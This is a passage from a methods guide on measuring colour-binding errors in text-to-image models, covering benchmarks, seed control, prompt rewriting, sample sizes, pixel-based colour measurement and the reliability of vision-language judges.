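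Another early set, T2I-CompBench, has 1,000 colour prompts. Huang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *T2I-CompBench++*, took 480 of them from an older collection and 200 from captions of photographs, and had ChatGPT write the rest. Most follow a template such as "a red flower and a yellow vase", and 200 have freer wording. Of the 300 test prompts, 200 use "seen" combinations of adjective and noun and 100 use "unseen" ones. "Seen" refers to the benchmark's own training prompts, not to the pictures from which an image model learned. An unseen combination could therefore be as common as a white plate, so the split is not the same as one between ordinary and counterfactual prompts. Huang and colleagues built swapped pairs for spatial prompts, such as a girl to the left of a horse and a horse to the left of a girl, but describe none for colours.

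Contrastive sets are built around the swap. *A Contrastive Compositional Benchmark for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces Winoground-T2I, a set of about 11,000 pairs of sentences with the same elements in a different order. A language model wrote the first sentence of each pair, and a fixed rule rearranged it to give the second, which is never more common than the first in ordinary language. Researchers can therefore test whether a model drifts towards the familiar version. In one example, which is very like the yellow banana but concerns direction, Stable Diffusion XL drew subjects facing away from a fence even when the prompt used the word "towards".

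The sentences are complicated, which is a drawback for a test of colour. Only 16% of the pairs involve a single category, such as colour or number, so a picture can fail for reasons unrelated to colour. Similar colours can also make a pair unusable. Two evaluators inspected 100 pairs and rejected one because fuchsia and purple were too hard to tell apart. *ColorSwap* (Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues, 2024) offers a cleaner source of swapped colours, in a dataset built to test whether models can match images with captions. The captions in each of its 1,000 pairs differ only in which object has which colour, and a tester could use them as prompts for an image generator.

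SemVarBench adds a third sentence. For each original prompt A, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, provide a version B, in which changing the word order changes the meaning, and a version C, in which the meaning stays the same. A vision-language model then scores how well a text matches an image, written S(text, image), from 0 to 1. If I_A and I_B are the images for A and B, the effect of the swap is

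γ(A, B) = |S(A, I_B) − S(A, I_A)| + |S(B, I_B) − S(B, I_A)|

and the final score is γ(A, B) − γ(A, C). A model does well if its pictures change when the meaning changes and stay the same otherwise. On colour, many models scored above 0.4, while most other categories were below 0.1.

Subtracting the effect of a harmless rewording is a good idea, and the reworded prompts in the example set allow the same check. But the vertical bars discard the direction of each change, and a test for bias needs to keep the actual colours. A model that always swapped the colours, drawing a red book and a blue mug for "a blue book and a red mug", would earn full marks because its pictures would still change with the meaning of the prompt. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score high while consistently making oranges blue and bananas green.

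*FineGRAIN* uses 25–30 handwritten prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure, with people rather than automatic scores judging whether the failure occurred. For colour binding, FLUX and three versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 succeeded on 93–97% of prompts, while the older Stable Diffusion XL managed 40%. The older model's low score is probably not due to chance, but 93% and 97% correspond to 28 and 29 successes out of 30, a difference of one picture. Stanford AIMS Lab's *FineGRAIN (T2I)* page describes an extended version of the data that covers 17 models, including several commercial ones. The labels record success or failure, not which wrong colour appeared, so a tester interested in the direction of errors would have to examine the images again.

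The choice of prompts can change which model looks best. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, had people rate four models on two sets of about 1,000 prompts each. Stable Diffusion XL had the highest average ratings on the first set and Google's Muse on the second, although significance tests showed that the two models performed similarly on the first. When the researchers kept only the prompts on which raters tended to agree, the different rating methods conflicted less, but the set became smaller and possibly easier. Dropping every banana image that is hard to judge could have the same effect in a colour test.

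### Why every condition needs the same seeds

The starting noise affects how well an image matches its prompt, as well as the pose of an object and the angle of the camera. *TIAM* measured this by generating images for 552 two-object prompts, using the same 64 seeds for each. For all six systems tested, the average success rate varied more between seeds than between systems. The good seeds differed between models because each model turns the same noise into a different picture.

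Later work found the same pattern in counting. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of various kinds and made 480 images with each of five seeds. The best seed got the count right in 41.0% of its images, and the others in between 28.3% and 31.9%. Chance alone would produce a spread this large about once in 8,000 tries. The gap persisted with new kinds of object, where the best seed was right 38.3% of the time and the worst 17.5%.

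Li and colleagues attribute this to layout. Some seeds tend to spread objects across the picture, which leaves room for four, while others crowd them into a small area. Layout could plausibly affect colour too, since overlapping objects are harder to keep apart, but these experiments tested counting and position. There is less evidence on colour. *TIAM* shows a few pictures from seeds selected with colour prompts. Given a bad seed and a prompt for a red lion and a blue moon, Stable Diffusion 2 produced a blue lion and a yellow moon.

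There is less agreement on why some noise works better. *Noise Projection* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a mismatch between training and use. During training, the noisy images that go with a given prompt occupy a particular part of the space of possible grids, but generation starts from noise that is chosen without regard to the prompt. *Determinism of Randomness* (Yan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) offers a geometric explanation, in which most small changes to the noise barely affect what the picture means, but changes in a few directions affect it a lot. The two explanations are compatible, and a test of colour errors doesn't depend on either.

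The starting noise strongly affects how closely an image follows the prompt. According to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), some starting noises give a faithful picture even with weak guidance, and others drift from the prompt even with strong guidance. A test with only a few seeds could therefore suggest that guidance fails to prevent yellow bananas when it works for most seeds. In *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection*, Zhang, Liu and Hong (2026) could predict which seeds would do well from the model's attention to the main words of the prompt in the first few steps. *Noise-Level Diffusion Guidance* (2025) reports gains from adjusting the noise in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, so newer models are affected too.

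A tester should draw one list of seeds at random and use it for every prompt. If the blue bananas came from seeds 1 to 50 and the blue books from seeds 51 to 100, a difference between them might reflect the seeds. A shared list also lets the tester compare each blue banana directly with a blue book that started from the same noise. The tester shouldn't replace seeds that give ugly or confusing pictures, at least not in only one condition. Sharing seeds between models doesn't have these benefits, because a seed that helps one model may not help another.

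Many commercial products hide the seed. The best substitute for controlling it is to generate more images and run the conditions in random order, so that any change in the service during the test affects all conditions alike.

### Fixed settings and rewritten prompts

The other settings should stay fixed, including the model version, image size, number of steps and guidance. Ghosh and colleagues left each model at its defaults, which is reasonable for ranking models as most people use them. But default guidance differs between models, and guidance can change how often a model draws an object in its usual colour instead of the requested one. Unless the test varies guidance, it has to be the same for the banana and the book. A company may update a hosted model without changing its name, so it helps to finish the run within a day or two and repeat a few early prompts at the end.

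Prompt rewriting is harder to control. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), an early and unusually open account of the practice, explains that ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts before passing them on, both to improve the images and to enforce content rules. ChatGPT also expanded vague requests into detailed ones. OpenAI warned that the rewriting might change a prompt's meaning, and it sometimes added people that users hadn't asked for. A short, plain test prompt such as "a photo of a blue banana and a red mug" could easily be expanded in this way.

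The most reliable way to avoid prompt rewriting is to run an open model directly. Some commercial services offer a programming interface (API) with less processing between the user and the image model, but it may still change the prompt. OpenAI noted that the API and ChatGPT had different safeguards in some cases and could give different results. If a service returns the rewritten prompt with the picture, the tester should save it and check that both colours are still attached to the right objects.

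A tester who cannot see the final prompt can send the same requests through both routes and compare the error rates. A large difference suggests that a step in the product matters, though the two routes may also use different model versions. Asking the chatbot to pass the text on word for word may help, but its reply that it did so is weak evidence. Unrequested details in the picture do not prove that the chatbot rewrote the prompt, because image models often add content of their own when a prompt names a single object and little else, as Zhu and colleagues noticed in their work on Winoground-T2I. If the tester can neither see nor prevent the rewriting, the results describe the product and not its image model. In that case, each prompt should go into a new conversation, or earlier requests may influence later ones.

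### How many images to generate

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model fails more often on blue bananas than on blue books, and the true failure rates are 50% and 30%. The number of images needed depends on two choices. The significance level, usually 5%, is the accepted risk of finding a difference when there is none. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For failure rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, a standard formula for the number of images in each condition is

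n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that go with 5% and 80%. Here p̄ is 0.4, so

n = [1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.678]² / 0.2² ≈ 93

With only 30 images per condition, about as many as *FineGRAIN* has for colour binding, the chance of detecting this difference would be around 35%. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 40% versus 50%, takes about 388 images per condition.

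The formula assumes that the images are independent. If every picture comes from the same prompt with a new seed, that is a fair assumption, but the conclusion then applies only to that prompt. For a claim about unusual colours in general, pictures that share a prompt count for less, since an easy prompt tends to succeed with most seeds and a hard one to fail with most. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect

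1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of images per prompt and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Take ρ = 0.2 as an illustration. With eight images per prompt the design effect is 2.4, and the 93 images become 224, from 28 prompts. With 32 images per prompt it is 7.2, and the tester needs 672 images from 21 prompts. Making three times as many pictures saves only seven prompts, so new prompts are usually worth more than new seeds.

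Published tests vary widely in how many images they use per prompt. GenEval uses four, while *TIAM* recommends 32 for a stable score. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates the random error in a model's overall score at 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 2.4 points for FLUX.2 klein when each prompt has one image. Averaging over four fixed seeds roughly halves this error, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of images. Four images per prompt are enough to compare two models over hundreds of prompts, but too few to reliably estimate how often a model gets a single prompt right, such as one for a blue banana.

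At 93 seeds per prompt, the example set needs 4,278 images. The calculation behind the 93 treats the two conditions as separate samples. Shared seeds can lower the number needed if the same seeds tend to work well for both the banana and the book, but nobody knows in advance by how much, so 93 is a sensible number to plan for. Testing whether a colour swap adds more errors for the banana than for the book takes about twice as many images per condition, because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. With 46 prompts there are also hundreds of possible comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance, so the tester should write down the most important ones beforehand.

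### Refining a prompt until it works

Many users test a model by rewording a prompt until the picture comes out right. This is a good way to get a picture of a blue banana but a poor way to measure how often the model fails. Suppose a model draws a blue banana in 10% of attempts, whatever the wording. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The user will probably get a blue banana and credit the last wording, although it was no better than the others. Someone who gives up after three attempts has a 73% chance of seeing only failures, and may conclude that the model cannot produce a blue banana.

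Refining prompts by hand is also likely to involve unequal effort. A blue mug may need only one prompt while a blue banana takes thirty, and the final success rates then hide the difference the test was meant to find. The request also tends to change along the way, from a blue banana to a glossy blue plastic banana on a white background. Automated refinement can have the same problem. *RAISE* reports 98% on GenEval's one-colour prompts for a system that keeps revising the prompt and checking the pictures, so this figure doesn't measure how often the underlying model would have succeeded with the original wording.

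Better wordings are still worth looking for, provided the search is separate from the test. One can try ten wordings on a few seeds, with the same number of attempts for the banana and the book, and choose one by a rule set in advance. One then runs the test with that wording unchanged and new seeds, counting every image.

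## Measuring the colour that was drawn

Once the images are generated, the tester has to identify the colour of each banana, strawberry, book and mug. Doing this by eye is slow, so most published tests automate it in one of two ways. Some use software to locate the object and measure its pixels. Others ask a judge model, which is a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures, to name the colour. Pixel measurement takes more work to set up, but the calculation is the same whatever the object is. A judge model may have learned that bananas are yellow from much the same data as the image generator, so it may call a banana yellow even when it was drawn in another colour.

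### Finding the object and its coloured surface

The first step is to check that the object is in the picture. *GenColorBench* uses a small judge model, Janus-1.3B, to check for each object in the prompt with a question such as "Is there a car in the image", and measures colour only if every object is found. This helps avoid measuring the wrong thing, but discarding pictures can distort the result. Suppose 60 of 100 pictures show a blue banana and 40 a yellow one, and the judge model fails to recognise a third of the blue ones because they look unlike ordinary bananas. That leaves 40 of each, so the share of yellow bananas rises from 40% to 50%. A tester should count the discarded pictures in each condition and look at some of them.

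The next step is to outline the object. *GenColorBench* uses Grounded SAM, in which one network finds the rough location of a named object and a second, SAM, traces its edge. The outline of a red car also contains windows, tyres and headlights, which people don't expect to be red. *GenColorBench* therefore leaves out such parts, using lists that GPT-4o produced for each of 108 objects.

Such lists need checking by hand. The banana's list includes "stem" and "sticker", which makes sense, but also "peel". The book's list includes "cover", and the cat's includes "fur". If the software found and removed these parts, little coloured surface would be left to measure.

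When objects touch or overlap, pixels from a yellow mug can fall inside the banana's outline and look like leakage. When Shomer Chai and colleagues compared pictures before and after editing, they excluded those in which the two outlines mostly coincided. Smaller overlaps also matter in a test for leakage, so a simple precaution is to ignore any pixel that lies inside both outlines, along with a thin strip around each edge, where colours blend.

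### How far apart two colours are

Image files usually store a pixel as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, but equal steps in these numbers don't look equally large. CIELAB, which reduces this problem, describes the same colour with three other numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The other two are a*, which runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b*, which runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The plain CIELAB distance between two colours is

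ΔE = √[(ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²]

Pure yellow on a screen, (255, 255, 0), has the CIELAB values (97.1, −21.6, 94.5). The web colour "gold", (255, 215, 0), has (86.9, −1.9, 87.1). The distance is

ΔE = √(10.2² + 19.7² + 7.4²) ≈ 23

The published thresholds are 5 and 10, so a gold banana would fail a test that used this formula with pure yellow as its target, although many people would call the banana yellow. The model could therefore fail such a test even on "a yellow banana" in the example set.

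Plain distance exaggerates differences between vivid colours, and newer formulas correct for this. Yellow and gold are about 12 apart in one such formula, CIEDE2000, and 9.5 or 11.3 apart in another, ΔE_CMC, depending on the weight given to lightness. Shomer Chai and colleagues use a threshold of 10 and specify ΔE_CMC in their supplement, so whether gold counts as yellow depends on the lightness weight.

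The choice of target matters even more. *GenColorBench* takes its colours from two naming systems: the CSS names used in web design, and ISCC-NBS, an older system based on experiments with human observers. Yellow is (255, 255, 0) in CSS but a duller (217, 180, 81) in ISCC-NBS. The two are 52 apart in plain CIELAB distance, more than twice the distance between yellow and gold.

The ISCC-NBS blue, (59, 116, 192), is a believable colour for a mug in a photograph, but it is 97 from the CSS blue and only 56 from the CSS purple. A program that used CSS values for the example set's four colours (yellow, red, blue and purple) and picked the nearest would label this blue mug purple. Comparing hue alone avoids the mistake. Hue is the angle of a colour in the plane formed by a* and b*, and the mug's hue is 28 degrees from CSS blue and 50 degrees from CSS purple.

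A tester can also take the target colours from the model's own pictures. If several people agree that certain books and mugs are blue, the typical pixel values of those objects make a realistic target. The tester should then use the same target for the banana as for the book.

### Two recipes for the main colour

A blue mug in a photograph has highlights, shadows and reflections, so its pixels have hundreds of slightly different colours. Software has to reduce these to one colour before it can apply a threshold, and the two published methods do this differently.

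| Step | Shomer Chai and colleagues | *GenColorBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Find the main colour | Sort the object's pixels into five clusters of similar colour and take the one closest to the target, ignoring clusters that cover less than 20% of the object | Find the direction in the a*–b* plane along which the pixels vary most, then average them along it |
| Compare it with the target | ΔE_CMC | Distance in the a*–b* plane, CIEDE2000 and difference in hue |
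| Accept the colour if | The distance is below 10 | All three differences are below a threshold, typically 5 |

The first recipe is lenient towards the image model because it selects whichever large cluster best fits the prompt. A banana that is one quarter blue and three quarters yellow can pass as blue, or as yellow if the prompt asked for yellow. This leniency does little harm when testing whether the requested colour appears at all, but it could hide many of the partial failures that matter here.

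The second recipe draws on research by Witzel and Dewis into why bananas look yellow. It uses the fact that the lit and shaded parts of a mug differ a lot in lightness and strength of colour but much less in hue. The mug's pixels therefore form a streak in the a*–b* plane that points away from grey, and the direction of the streak gives the hue. The recipe also accepts a few neighbouring shades from the same naming system as matches. Even so, requiring a match on all three comparisons is strict, which may partly explain why no image model in the benchmark reached 50% on colour names.

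The streak can mislead if the object has one flat colour, because the small variation may be mostly noise. It also fails on objects with two colours. If half a banana is ISCC-NBS blue and half is ISCC-NBS yellow, the average has a* and b* values of about 4, which is nearly grey. The recipe would give a colour that appears nowhere on the banana, while the cluster recipe would probably classify the banana as blue.

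Neither recipe was designed to show which wrong colour an object has. To find that out, a tester can assign each pixel to a colour and record the shares, such as 48% blue, 46% yellow and 6% other. The shares preserve the evidence of partial leakage, and the tester can still apply any pass mark later.

Both recipes are vulnerable to lighting. Warm evening light shifts every pixel towards yellow, and a shadow can make a blue banana measure as black. Shomer Chai and colleagues leave lighting to future work. Using the same seeds for the banana and the book only partly helps, because the scene may change with the object. If the picture contains something that should be white, such as a plate, its measured colour gives a rough idea of the tint.

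### How well judge models see colour

Asking a judge model is much simpler, but *GenColorBench* found it unreliable for exact shades. The paper tested seven vision-language models on 2,464 images of single objects, rendered in the 3D program Blender so that the true colour of each was known. The models had three tasks: naming the colour freely, choosing its red, green and blue values from a list, and answering yes or no to a proposed colour.

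| Task | Best judge, 29 ISCC-NBS categories | Best judge, CSS colours |
|---|---|---|
| Free naming | 27.34% | 12.17% |
| Multiple choice | 45.81% | 24.73% |
| Yes or no | 49.01% | 35.13% |
| Pixel measurement, for comparison | 96.46% | 92.00% |

On the yes/no questions, the best judge scored 49.01% and the others between 35% and 44%, while flipping a coin would score 50% if half the correct answers were "yes". Scores this low suggest that the judges made consistent errors, such as rejecting correct shades, as well as being poor at recognising colours.

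The comparison doesn't show that model judges would do as badly in a test with bananas. Its 29 categories include "yellowish pink" and "olive brown", which are much harder to judge than yellow and blue. All seven judges were small open models with at most about eight billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Pixel measurement also benefited from clean renderings of single objects, whose colours closely follow the reference values. Its 96% score would probably fall on generated photographs with clutter and mixed lighting.

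Questions about colour are a better choice than scores for a whole prompt. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how similar an image and its prompt are, and VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. Shomer Chai and colleagues give two examples in which both scores were higher for a prompt with the wrong colours than for the correct one. In one, the wrong prompt only swapped the colours of a hat and a backpack. Such scores could therefore miss the swaps that a binding test looks for.

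### Judges that expect the usual colour

Random mistakes by a judge make a test less precise, but mistakes that favour the usual colour can make an unbiased image model look biased. Suppose a model draws the right colour 70% of the time when asked for a blue banana and 70% of the time when asked for a blue book. If the judge reads 15% of the bananas drawn blue as yellow and makes no other mistakes, the measured success rates are 59.5% for bananas and 70% for books. The difference looks like a learned association in the image model but comes entirely from the judge.

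*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether automatic scores favour typical images. Each test item has a text, such as "An animal stands near a pond with exactly two bamboo stalks in the background", and two pictures. One shows an unusual animal, such as a penguin, in a scene that matches the text. The other shows a more typical animal, such as a robin, but gets a detail of the scene wrong. The correct picture should always score higher, and the human raters preferred it every time. On about 1,000 items, CLIPScore failed 71.62% of the time and the reward model PickScore 70.20%. VQAScore and GPT-4o failed more than 45% of the time, and GPT-5 24.07%.

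For comparison, a score that depended on neither the wrong detail nor how typical the animal was would fail about half the time. Failure rates around 70% therefore suggest a pull towards typical pictures, but rates just above 45% could mean that the judge often missed the wrong detail. Roy and colleagues also counted ties as failures. When GPT-5 failed on animals and objects, the wrong picture's average lead was zero, so those failures were ties and not preferences for the typical picture.

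The link to colour is also indirect. Colour was only one of several details the researchers altered, along with number and position, and they altered it on side elements such as the water in a pond. So a judge that prefers an image of a robin with the wrong number of bamboo stalks won't necessarily classify a blue banana as yellow.

Two studies of how vision-language models read colours test this more directly. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) edited photographs of 575 objects to give them unusual colours, for example by making a strawberry blue, while preserving texture and shading. They then asked three models, each with about seven billion parameters, questions such as "What color is this strawberry?"

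| Model | Usual colour | Unusual colour |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.09% | 81.74% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.22% | 83.65% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.78% | 82.61% |

The unusual colours lowered the models' accuracy by 0.4 to 4.2 percentage points. Most mistakes confused neighbouring hues, such as gold, orange and yellow, so they did not come from answering with the usual colour. When Golovanevsky and colleagues decoded the models' intermediate layers, the usual colour still became slightly more probable for a while before the models settled on the colour in the picture. The expectation of a usual colour therefore rarely determined the answer for these photographs.

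The wording of the question mattered far more. When the same models were shown a strawberry in an unusual colour and asked "What color are most strawberries?", they were right only 38–47% of the time, often naming the colour in the picture instead. A tester should therefore ask about "this banana" rather than about bananas in general.

The later study *When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect in newer models when the picture contained little colour. The researchers took black-and-white line drawings of 220 objects and 25 plain shapes, coloured in between 0% and 100% of each, and asked, "What color is the [object] in the image?" When a drawing had no colour, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B named the object's usual colour in 15–25% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and the human participants never did, and no model invented colours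 for plain shapes.

Partly coloured objects gave a similar result. Once 20% of an object had its usual colour, all five models named that colour for most objects, while people answered "white" about 70% of the time. Above 55%, models and people nearly always named the usual colour. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the coloured percentage accurately when asked for it, so misjudging how much was coloured doesn't alone explain the models' answers.

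The two studies are consistent if expectations matter mainly when the visual evidence is weak. The edited strawberries were blue all over, which is clearer evidence of colour than an uncoloured outline gives. This is only one possible reading, because the studies used different models and it is strange to ask what colour a line drawing is. But it suggests that a judge will read a plainly blue banana correctly and lean towards yellow in the pictures most likely to come from leakage, where the banana is pale, shadowed or only partly blue.

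One way to reduce this risk is to cut a patch from inside the banana's outline and ask for the colour of the patch alone, since Nemitz and colleagues found that models judged plain shapes much as people did. If answers for the patch and the whole picture differ more for bananas than for books, the judge's expectations are probably affecting the results. Another way is to ask what percentage of the banana is blue and what percentage is yellow, because some models estimate percentages more faithfully than they name colours.

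### GenEval's drift from human judgement

A scorer that works well at first can become inaccurate as image models improve. GenEval's scorer locates objects with a detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, then masks the background and has CLIP choose the colour. At its release in 2023, the scorer agreed with human raters on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the raters were unanimous.

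In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with eight image models and more than 23,000 human ratings. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the GenEval score was 2.4 points above the human score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, released in 2025, it was 17.7 points below, at 75.4% against 93.1%. When the prompts were rewritten to add detail, the same model's human score was 96.7%, which is further evidence that GenEval is now too easy.

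Kamath and colleagues attribute much of the drift to the detector. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people, and the detector did not recognise a table drawn by a newer model. It also mislabelled a toothbrush floating above a bus as a bird. The detector could plausibly fail to recognise a blue banana too, since COCO presumably contains hardly any. It would then reject correct pictures more often in the counterfactual condition than in the ordinary one.

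The 17.7-point gap covers everything GenEval tests, including counting and position, so it doesn't show how far GenEval's colour scores have drifted. It is also a difference between totals, in which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pictures cancel out. That is how the scorer could disagree with people on about one image in six at release, yet have a gap of only 2.4 points for an older model. To check a scorer for a colour test, one has to compare its answer with people's answers for each picture.

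GenEval 2 replaces the detector and CLIP with a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and asks about each element of a prompt separately. For "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", one of the seven questions is "What color are the bicycles?" The method, called Soft-TIFA, records the probability p that the model assigns to each correct answer and combines the N probabilities into a score for the whole prompt:

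score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Because the probabilities are multiplied, one clear failure is enough to make the whole score low. In the example, the picture had the wrong number of both bicycles and cows. The two answers about counts had probabilities of almost zero and the other five had 0.99, which gives a score of 0.01, compared with 0.71 for an ordinary average.

Kamath and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore using the same judge. It also lost less accuracy on image models newer than the judge, though the researchers warn that it may drift over a longer period. They recommend open judges, because a company can change or withdraw a closed one and make earlier results impossible to reproduce.

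The separate questions are the most useful change for a colour test because they let a tester keep the answer about the banana's colour even if the mug is missing, and record the probability of "yellow" as well as "blue". But the judge is still a vision-language model, and separate questions do not remove its learned association between bananas and yellow.

### When people need to look

People don't have to label all 4,278 images, but they should check a random sample from each condition. They should calculate agreement separately for each condition, because a judge model could be right on every book and wrong on many bananas, and an overall figure could hide this. If raters check 100 blue bananas and find that the software misread five, its true error rate on them is probably between about 2% and 11%. The tester can then see whether an error of that size could explain the difference between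 bananas and books. People should also check images where the pixel measurement and the judge model disagree, and images close to the threshold.

Raters should answer "What colour is the banana?" without seeing the prompt. Asking whether the picture matches "a blue banana" encourages them to be lenient, and a "no" doesn't record which colour they saw. The possible answers should include "more than one colour" and "can't tell". People with a colour vision deficiency may give different answers, so Nemitz and colleagues recruited only participants without a diagnosed deficiency.

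Lighting is a common source of disagreement. Kamath and colleagues' instructions to raters include a picture made for "a purple wine glass and a black apple", in which the apple could pass for very dark purple. They suggest treating it as a black apple that reflects its purple surroundings, but tell raters to use their own judgement in such cases. A rater who names the surface colour would answer "black", while one who names the pixel colour might answer "purple". The difference matters in a test for leakage, because a blue banana beside a shiny yellow mug may have a physically correct yellow reflection. The instructions should state which of the two colours raters should name.

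People also differ on how much of an object must be blue, for example, before they call it blue. The 173 participants in the study by Nemitz and colleagues set the minimum at 60% on average if asked before seeing the drawings and 52% if asked afterwards. When they judged the drawings, they started using the colour's name at about 33% and 26% respectively. They were least confident when 20–55% of the object was coloured. Raters told to answer "blue" if more than half the banana is blue will therefore not apply that rule reliably, and software can measure the share more accurately.

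People disagree about which name fits some colours, such as those between gold and yellow or between blue and purple. Differences between languages add to the disagreement. Russian, for example, has separate everyday words for light and dark blue. *GenColorBench* uses only English names and acknowledges that other languages divide colours differently. Raters should at least share the language of the prompts.

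Three raters per picture are usually enough for a majority. When Kamath and colleagues had three people judge each GenEval picture, all three agreed on 85.1% of them. The tester can keep banana pictures whose colour is disputed as a separate group and run the analysis twice, counting them all as blue and then all as yellow. If bananas fail more often than books both times, the disputed pictures don't affect that finding.

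## Testing whether the errors lean towards the usual colour

Once every object has a measured colour, the tester tabulates the colour each prompt requested against the colour the model drew. This direction test shows whether the wrong colours are scattered or are mostly the object's typical colour.

The tester has to decide in advance which colour counts as typical, or almost any cluster of errors could be read as a lean towards the usual colour. The best guide to the typical colour is the images the model produces when the prompt has no colour word. Even then, the cause of an error can be unclear. In *Diffusion Lens* (2024), a study of text encoders, an image model asked for "a black bird and a green bear" kept drawing a black bear. The study suggests that the phrase "black bear", the name of a species, is common in the training data and influenced the model. But bears are also brown and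 white, and the prompt asked for a black bird, so the bird's colour may have leaked to the bear. Asking for a red bird and a green bear would show whether the bear still turns black.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. A model has drawn two swapped pairs, one with a banana and a car and one with a hat and a backpack, using the same 200 seeds for every prompt. The table shows only the colours of the banana and the hat.

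| Prompt | Blue | Yellow | Green | Other | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue banana, yellow car | 140 | 50 | 7 | 3 | 60 |
| Yellow banana, blue car | 4 | 190 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Blue hat, yellow backpack | 165 | 21 | 4 | 10 | 35 |
| Yellow hat, blue backpack | 20 | 165 | 5 | 10 | 35 |

The blue banana failed in 30% of its images and the yellow banana in 5%, a gap of 25 percentage points. The standard error of such a gap is

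√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.05 × 0.95/200] ≈ 0.036

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 18 to 32 points. The hat failed equally often in both versions, so its gap is 0, with an interval of about −7 to 7. The banana's gap is therefore 25 points larger than the hat's, with an interval of about 15 to 35.

Both pairs have 70 failures in 400 images. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would give each of them 82.5% and miss the difference.

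The formula treats the two sets of images as separate samples. With shared seeds, the tester can also look at the seeds that failed for only one of the two versions. Suppose 54 seeds failed only for the blue banana, 4 only for the yellow one and 6 for both. A model without a lean would split the 58 seeds that failed only once roughly evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split of 54 to 4. In this case the interval stays at about 18 to 32 points.

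The lopsided result counts against a simple mix-up between the objects. If the model swapped or leaked colours at the same rate for all objects, it would turn yellow bananas blue as often as it turned blue bananas yellow. Instead, it turned 4 yellow bananas blue and 50 blue bananas yellow. The hats had roughly equal numbers of errors in the two directions, 20 and 21.

Some of those 50 bananas may still be yellow because of the car. Using a red car instead removes this possibility. Suppose "a blue banana and a red car" gives 44 yellow bananas in 200 images, while "a blue hat and a red backpack" gives 4 yellow hats. Neither prompt mentions yellow, so the difference between 22% and 2% must have to do with the banana. The tester should calculate these percentages from all 200 images, not only from the failures. If only five hats were the wrong colour and four of them were yellow, 80% of the failures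 would be yellow, even though only 2% of the images had a yellow hat.

Green bananas need their own column because a green banana may be unripe, as bananas in photographs often are, or a blend of the requested blue and the usual yellow. Most error counts also don't divide wrong colours finely enough. *Draw and Tell*, for instance, separates colours requested for the other object from all other wrong colours, but a direction test also has to separate the usual colour from the rest.

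### Breaking the usual pairings

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* used Stable Diffusion 2 to choose captions for pictures of two fruits or vegetables in natural or unnatural colours. For a naturally coloured carrot beside an aubergine, the right caption was "an orange carrot and another object", and the caption that tested for misbinding called the carrot purple. With natural colours, the classifier chose the other object's colour 64% of the time and the right one 21%. With unnatural colours, the figures were 34% and 62%.

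The study summarises the direction of the errors with a measure from *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022), an earlier study of vision-language models. If C is the share of correct choices and M is the share that pick the other object's colour, the measure is

(M − C + 1) / 2

A value of 0.5 means the two are equally common, and higher values mean more misbinding. The value fell from 0.71 for natural colours to 0.36 for unnatural ones. For an OpenCLIP model with the same text encoder, it fell from 0.88 to 0.37.

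The proposed explanation is that "carrot" already implies orange, so a caption about a purple carrot covers both colours in the picture, while "orange carrot" omits the purple. The learned association therefore leads the classifier away from orange, whereas in image generation it would shift the carrot towards orange. The direction of the errors in one task therefore doesn't predict their direction in the other.

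The unnatural pictures, which came from DALL-E 3, were also easier than the natural ones. When a picture contained a single object, the classifier named its colour correctly every time in the unnatural set and 78% of the time in the natural set. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer pictures. The remaining 34% of misbinding suggests that the classifier confuses colours even without the influence of the usual pairings.

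### Binding errors without a typical colour

CompColor, the benchmark by Shomer Chai and colleagues, removes typical colours on purpose and measures the errors that remain. The researchers generated 140 named web colours on five single objects each, with ten seeds. They kept a colour only if the generated colour's average distance from the target was below 15 for both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, which left 35 colours. If these models then fail on prompts with two objects, the cause is unlikely to be an inability to match the colour word to its colour.

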